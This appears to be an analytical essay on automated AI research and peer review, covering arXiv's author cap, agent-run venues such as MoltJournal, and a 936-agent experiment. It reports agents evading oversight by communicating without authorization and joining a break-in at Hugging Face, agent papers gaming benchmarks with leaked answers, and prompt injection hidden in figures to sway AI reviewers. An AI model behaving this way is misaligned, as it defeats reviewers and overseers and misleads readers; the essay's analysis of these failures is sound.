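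AI reviewers have less in common when they write freely. Kim and colleagues found that their criticisms overlapped more than human reviewers' did, but most pairs still made different points. Kuhle's model can allow for such differences. If each AI-written paper adopts the AI's answer only half the time and is otherwise as good as a careful paper, the limit without AI review rises from 37.5% to 75%.

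*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) also partly supports his model of the AI reviewer. It found that models are more likely to accept a wrong solution if it resembles their own. This supports the assumption that an AI reviewer is lenient toward papers that agree with it, but provides little evidence about *r*, the chance that the reviewer accepts a paper that disagrees with it. The harm depends on the value of *r* when the AI is wrong. A reviewer that good evidence can persuade would have a high *r* in those cases and do little harm.

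Liu and colleagues describe the numbers in their model of the game between authors and reviewers as illustrative, and they list what researchers would need to measure. They cite a test in which AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of papers reporting experiments that never took place, so some automated reviewing does reward appearance. But ICML's randomized comparison of two policies on reviewers' use of AI found almost no effect on scores or decisions. This is only weak evidence against the model, because reviewers under both policies broke the rules, and reviewers who are allowed to use AI are not necessarily careless.

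### Findings that would decide between them

| Model or proposal | Findings that would support it | Findings that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhle on attention | As submissions grow, journals referee fewer unknown authors and check famous ones less | Unknown authors get as many full reviews as before |
| Kuhle on AI review | AI reviewers reject correct papers more often when these contradict the model's own answer | They accept correct papers equally often either way |
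| Liu and colleagues | Reviewers given more papers check less, and less checking favors acceptance-oriented work of lower value | Either effect is absent or reversed, or the favored work proves just as valuable |
| Achim | Reviewers give less time in fields where a paper's scope has become a worse guide to quality | Review time holds up in those fields |
| Ma | Reviewers with blueprints find more errors per hour, and save more time than authors spend | Authors spend more time than reviewers save |

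The prediction about AI review may be the easiest to test. Researchers could collect questions that a model reliably gets wrong but that a proof or replication has since settled, then give the model pairs of papers of similar quality, one reaching its mistaken answer and one reaching the correct answer. The share of correct papers it accepted would be a direct estimate of *r*. Researchers could also test the effect of workload, because conferences already assign papers by software and could randomly vary the number per reviewer. Measuring the scientific value of the papers they accept would take years, and Liu and colleagues warn against using citations or acceptances as the only measure, since those may reward the same superficial qualities.

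## Attempts to govern automated research output

Several remedies that follow from the models are now in use. Preprint servers have limited how much one person can submit, and at least one new venue requires people who publish there to review as well. Most of these measures are less than a year old, so less is known about their effects than their rules.

### arXiv's cap

Since October 1, 2026, arXiv has limited submitters in every field to two new submissions each per calendar month. A paper that moderators reject counts toward the limit, but one that its author withdraws before it is public does not. An older rule, which 闻乐 (2026) of the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI dates to 2024, also limits each person to three active submissions at a time.

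Boboris (2026) gives arXiv's reasons for the cap in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Before AI, there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, and volunteer moderators restrained people who far exceeded it. AI tools have raised that limit. September's submissions produced almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. arXiv calls the cap a stopgap while it improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

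| Month | Submissions | Average growth per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 | |
| September 2024 | 20,569 | 10% |
| September 2026 | 40,363 | 40% |

Submissions in arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in the last two years, while those in other categories roughly doubled. arXiv complained of thin papers with a narrow scope and of "salami" papers, where authors split one study into separate submissions.

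arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, the first month of its author cap, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4% more than in September, but it doesn't show that the cap failed. Submissions had been growing by just under 3% a month, which would have meant about 41,500 in October. The actual number was 1.5% higher. Submissions also rise and fall with the academic year and conference deadlines, so a gap that small could have many causes. arXiv applied the cap to every field on the same day, so there is no control group for comparison.

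The total is also a poor measure of whether the cap is achieving arXiv's aims. Most researchers probably never submit three papers in a month, so the cap doesn't affect them, and the total can keep rising as their numbers grow. Better evidence would be the number of papers per submitter, the share that moderators reject and the number of support tickets, all tracked over several months. If arXiv had first applied the cap to half of its fields, it could have compared them with the other half.

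The cap is easy to get around because it counts a paper only against the person who submits it, not the coauthors. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns submitting. Avasthi (2026), who argues for sharing research early and openly, points out that arXiv advises coauthors to coordinate who submits, and that a paper mill can do the same.

Avasthi's wider objection is that the cap ties the pace of published science to the time volunteers can spare. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, has said that a fairly small share of authors cause much of the strain, and Avasthi thinks the remedy should target them. As examples of others the cap would affect, she gives a laboratory with three papers ready after two years of work and a student posting the chapters of a thesis. Because rejected submissions count toward the cap, she expects authors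 to hold back work that a moderator might not like. She also complains that arXiv has set no criteria for lifting the cap.

A laboratory can avoid the cap by having a second member submit the third paper, so the cap most restricts people who work alone, including students like the one in Avasthi's example. But Zhao and colleagues found that authors working alone or in small teams have the highest rates of hallucinated references, so the cap may affect its intended targets more often than Avasthi suggests.

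The cap also changes which papers become public. Someone whose automated research system writes a paper a day can post only two of about 30 each month. Lawford's model of quotas assumes that authors will choose their best work. If they choose their most striking results instead, they will drop negative results first, and readers will see a more heavily selected sample than before.

### Other limits and penalties

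arXiv had already made it harder to get in. Since January 21, 2026, first-time submitters have needed the endorsement of an established arXiv author in their field, as Library Learning Space (2026) reports. Previously, an email address from a reputable institution was enough. In computer science, arXiv also stopped accepting review articles and position papers that had not passed peer review. The Decoder notes that these were never an official category and that moderators had let them in at their discretion. With so many changes in about a year, it would be hard to credit a later fall in submissions to any one of them.

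Some machine-learning conferences also limit papers per author, and they count every coauthor. This closes arXiv's loophole but can penalize coauthors who are within the limit. If the limit is two and a professor coauthors three papers, each led by a different student, the conference has to reject one. The student who led that paper then has nothing under review, while the professor still has two papers.

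Research funders also struggle with the volume of applications. The US National Institutes of Health announced in 2025 that it would accept at most six applications a year from each principal investigator (the scientist who leads a project) and would not accept any that AI had substantially developed. A grant application names few principal investigators, so counting it toward each one's limit does less harm to people who aren't responsible for the excess.

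arXiv's penalty for unchecked AI output is a year's suspension. CERN Courier (2026) quotes its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, on the standard of proof, which is "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". Examples include references to papers that do not exist and comments the model left in the text, such as a note telling the author to fill in the real numbers. A high standard is sensible, because authors can copy a nonexistent reference from Google Scholar without using AI at all.

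arXiv may not be able to enforce the rule. In Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026), Richardson, a research-integrity expert, doubts that it can work at arXiv's scale. If invalid references were as common on arXiv as in the 2025 conference papers that GhostCite examined, arXiv would have received about 680 papers with invalid references in October alone. People would also have to check each case by hand, because most of the references that GhostCite's software flagged were valid.

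Developers can also remove this fault with software, as Google did in ScientistTwo. Someone using that system is unlikely to be punished under the rule, even if the paper's main result is the luckiest of many results. The suspension still gives people a reason to check what they post, and the endorsement requirement makes it harder for a suspended author to return under another name.

### Separate venues for AI research

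Other researchers have built venues for automated work. *AgentRxiv* (March 2025) is a preprint server for agents that runs as a local web application. A group of agents searches the server for papers by other groups and uploads its own when it finishes. This is meant to let agents build on earlier results, but it also means that a wrong result can spread from one group to the next.

The platform in *aiXiv* (2025) adds automated review and a check for prompt injection (hidden instructions meant to sway an AI reviewer). Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, summarizes a report that the researcher Nick Brown found such instructions in the figures of published papers. A newer platform, *AiraXiv* (2026), is open to both human and AI scientists.

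MoltJournal, which Petter Törnberg of the University of Amsterdam designed and runs, departs further from human publishing. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) explains the reasoning behind it. Agents submit, review and revise papers under rules that software enforces, without an editor-in-chief. They must spend credits to publish, and they earn credits only by writing reviews that an editor judges adequate. If each paper required three reviews and three credits, and each adequate review earned one credit, an operator would have to supply 300 adequate reviews to publish 100 papers. The supply of reviewing would then grow with the number of papers, whereas in Kuhle's model it is fixed.

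The journal judges a paper's significance separately from whether its evidence supports its claims. It can therefore accept sound replications and negative results, and significance affects only how much attention a paper gets. Where possible, the journal draws reviewers from different model families to limit shared errors. It records every submission, review and decision in a public log.

Törnberg acknowledges that credits could encourage superficial reviews or deals between operators, and suggests that agents also review the reviews. This only works if some reviewer in the chain can recognize a bad review. He also warns that rules that work for people may not work for agents, citing a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's security tests found an unauthorized way to communicate. They divided up their work, and about 700 of them took part in a break-in at the AI company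 Hugging Face. He proposes comparing matched groups of agents under different publishing rules. He presents MoltJournal as an illustration and reports no results from it yet.

### The 936-agent experiment

A much larger trial ended in November 2026, when alphaXiv, a site where researchers discuss preprints, released *A Society of AI Scientists*. Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall led the study. For twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 human laboratories shared a preprint server and a chat workspace and produced 936 studies. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes the experiment in detail. People provided the hardware, budgets and topics but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Most studies trained or examined small language models, so other agents could check the results by running code. The agents also kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the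 files they came from.

In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly withdrew or changed their own claims before publication, 32 times in all. After negative results began to earn the same credit as positive ones, other agents cited both equally often. Only 22.6% of all studies reported support for their main hypothesis. Agents reproduced every headline finding they recomputed from the saved files.

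In the last week, one laboratory's agents founded their own journal. It processed 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or about four cents each. When the referees stopped because their credits ran out, the agent acting as editor read the code of three waiting papers instead. Within 15 minutes it found a serious fault in each. One program looked up the answer key, one prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and one script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own paper and found leaked test answers. Without them, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6% and the result was no longer statistically significant, so the agent withdrew the paper.

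The journal's ordinary referees, who saw only the text, did much worse. They caught a known flaw in 11 of 16 papers, but raised the same objection to 10 of the corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. Their objections therefore gave almost no indication of whether the authors had dealt with the problem.

The referees' criticisms were still useful as ideas for tests. A guest editor turned 276 of them into scripts and ran these on the papers' data. Tests of criticisms that referees had called major overturned the paper's main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases, and tests of minor ones did so in 24 of 120. A venue that uses AI referees would do better to run the checks they suggest than to count their votes.

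The agents were worst at interpretation. Of 552 abstracts reporting null results, 68% presented the lack of a significant effect as proof of no effect. In one case, agents plotted thousands of errors caused by model usage limits and described them as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reported that the agents' research was more rigorous than human research, but the evidence for this is weak. Two Gemini models compared 202 of the studies with human preprints from the same months and rated the agents' work about two points higher for rigor on a ten-point scale. They too were given only the text, and the same experiment had shown that such judges can be unreliable. The agents' overall advantage also came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured replication process. Papers from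 the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones.

The gap in novelty was only 0.39 points in that comparison but much wider in a second one, which covered how to train models on new tasks without losing old skills. There, 90% of the human papers introduced something new, such as a method or benchmark, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents because all the human papers had been accepted at major conferences, which select for novelty.

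In controlled trials, agents that could see each other's scores converged on an early leader's approach instead of exploring others. A venue with a public ranking could therefore lead hundreds of agents to do nearly the same research.

### Requiring logs and code

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code for AI-generated research, because an auditor who has them finds far more faults than one with only the paper. Avasthi would instead offer an incentive, by having preprint servers quickly release papers that link their claims to data, code and a record of what AI did, and hold the others for a closer look. Either approach would shift some of the work of checking to authors.

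Storage is probably the smallest obstacle. If each of arXiv's roughly 42,000 monthly papers came with a gigabyte of records, a year's records would take up about 500 terabytes. At around $20 per terabyte per month, storing them would cost about $10,000 a month. Trained models and raw data can be hundreds of times larger, so a venue would have to decide what authors could leave out.

Confidentiality is a harder problem. A log may contain patients' details, passwords or ideas for the laboratory's next study, and it can reveal the authors' names to reviewers who aren't supposed to know them. Authors could remove this material, but an auditor would then have to trust that they removed nothing else. A venue could instead let only its own auditors see the full log, which would protect the authors, but other readers would have to rely on the venue's judgment.

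People and agents can also forge records. Avasthi argues that it would be much harder to fake a convincing trail for thousands of empty papers than to attach a real one to honest work. This is true of records that others can test, such as code that has to reproduce a result, but less so of a plain text log, which a language model can write in seconds. An operator can mislead readers without forging anything by running a system 20 times and submitting the genuine log of the best run. To prevent that, the venue would need to know about each run before it started, as readers did with Fujimura's registered plan.

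Someone then has to read the records. A venue could audit a random sample of papers. If it audited 5%, an author who posted two papers a month would have a 71% chance of at least one audit within a year. At arXiv's volume, that rate would require about 2,100 audits a month. AI could do most of the reading, but if it raised false alarms at the same rate as the auditor that Luo and colleagues tested, people might have to look into 600 false alarms a month. Random audits are therefore more realistic for a journal with a few hundred submissions than for a preprint server.

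No large journal or conference appears to require full execution logs yet. The closest examples are experiments. MoltJournal records what each model contributed, and alphaXiv published its agents' code, data, reviews and chat logs with the papers.

Venues that let AI make decisions need to keep records too. Torres describes a protein design competition, run by Anthropic and the company Adaptyv, in which an AI system helps choose which designs go to laboratory testing. The organizers published the system's prompt, which includes the criteria, but no documentation of the software that runs it, so entrants can't check how the system applied those criteria.

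### Responsibility for work that nobody has read

arXiv's rule that authors take full responsibility for a paper works if they have read it. With an automated system, it is possible that nobody has, and the fault may lie with the operator who ran the system, the developer who built it or the venue that published the result.

Operators have the weakest excuse, because even if a system writes more papers than its operator can read, the operator doesn't have to publish them all. Posting an unread paper is therefore a choice they can answer for. Törnberg also places accountability with identifiable people or organizations, because operators can copy, replace or reconfigure their agents. For this reason, MoltJournal ties each agent's record to a lasting operator, to stop operators from abandoning an agent with a bad reputation and starting again with a new one.

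Operators can't reasonably find every fault in a system they didn't build. To avoid DeepScientist's invented references, for example, each operator would have had to check every reference, while the developers could have fixed the cause once for everyone. When the same error appears in papers from many operators, the developer should have to warn those operators, as the maker of a faulty instrument would. This requires papers to name the system and version that produced them.

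A venue is responsible for the checks it claims to have made. arXiv tells readers that its moderation is not peer review, so it does not break a promise to them by hosting a false result. A journal that describes a paper as reviewed is responsible for that review, even if all its reviewers are AI agents. The journal also needs a person with the authority to correct or withdraw a paper when the agents make a mistake.

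Sometimes one organization has all three roles. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI added a paper to its public mathematics collection that gives the exact exponent for matrix multiplication, a measure of how fast the work grows as the tables of numbers get larger. The paper names no human authors. Torres points out that its Lean proof covers only methods that avoid division, while the paper's theorem also allows division. Readers have no author to ask whether this gap matters, but OpenAI can't pass the question on to another developer or publisher.

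In a preprint on quantum gravity from the same week, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran of Stanford credits several of the calculations and proofs to a long collaboration with GPT-6 Astra. He followed the more conventional practice of not listing the model as an author, so he is the one who has to answer questions about that work.

Other researchers can also do the reading. The mathematicians Sahay, Sawin and Silberman have proposed an open project to turn Alpöge's Lean-only proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis into one that people can follow. The project would coordinate efforts to check and simplify the proof, sort out the related literature and study any new mathematics it contains. Volunteers may do this for one of the most famous problems in mathematics, but few are likely to do it for the thousands of ordinary papers that nobody has read.
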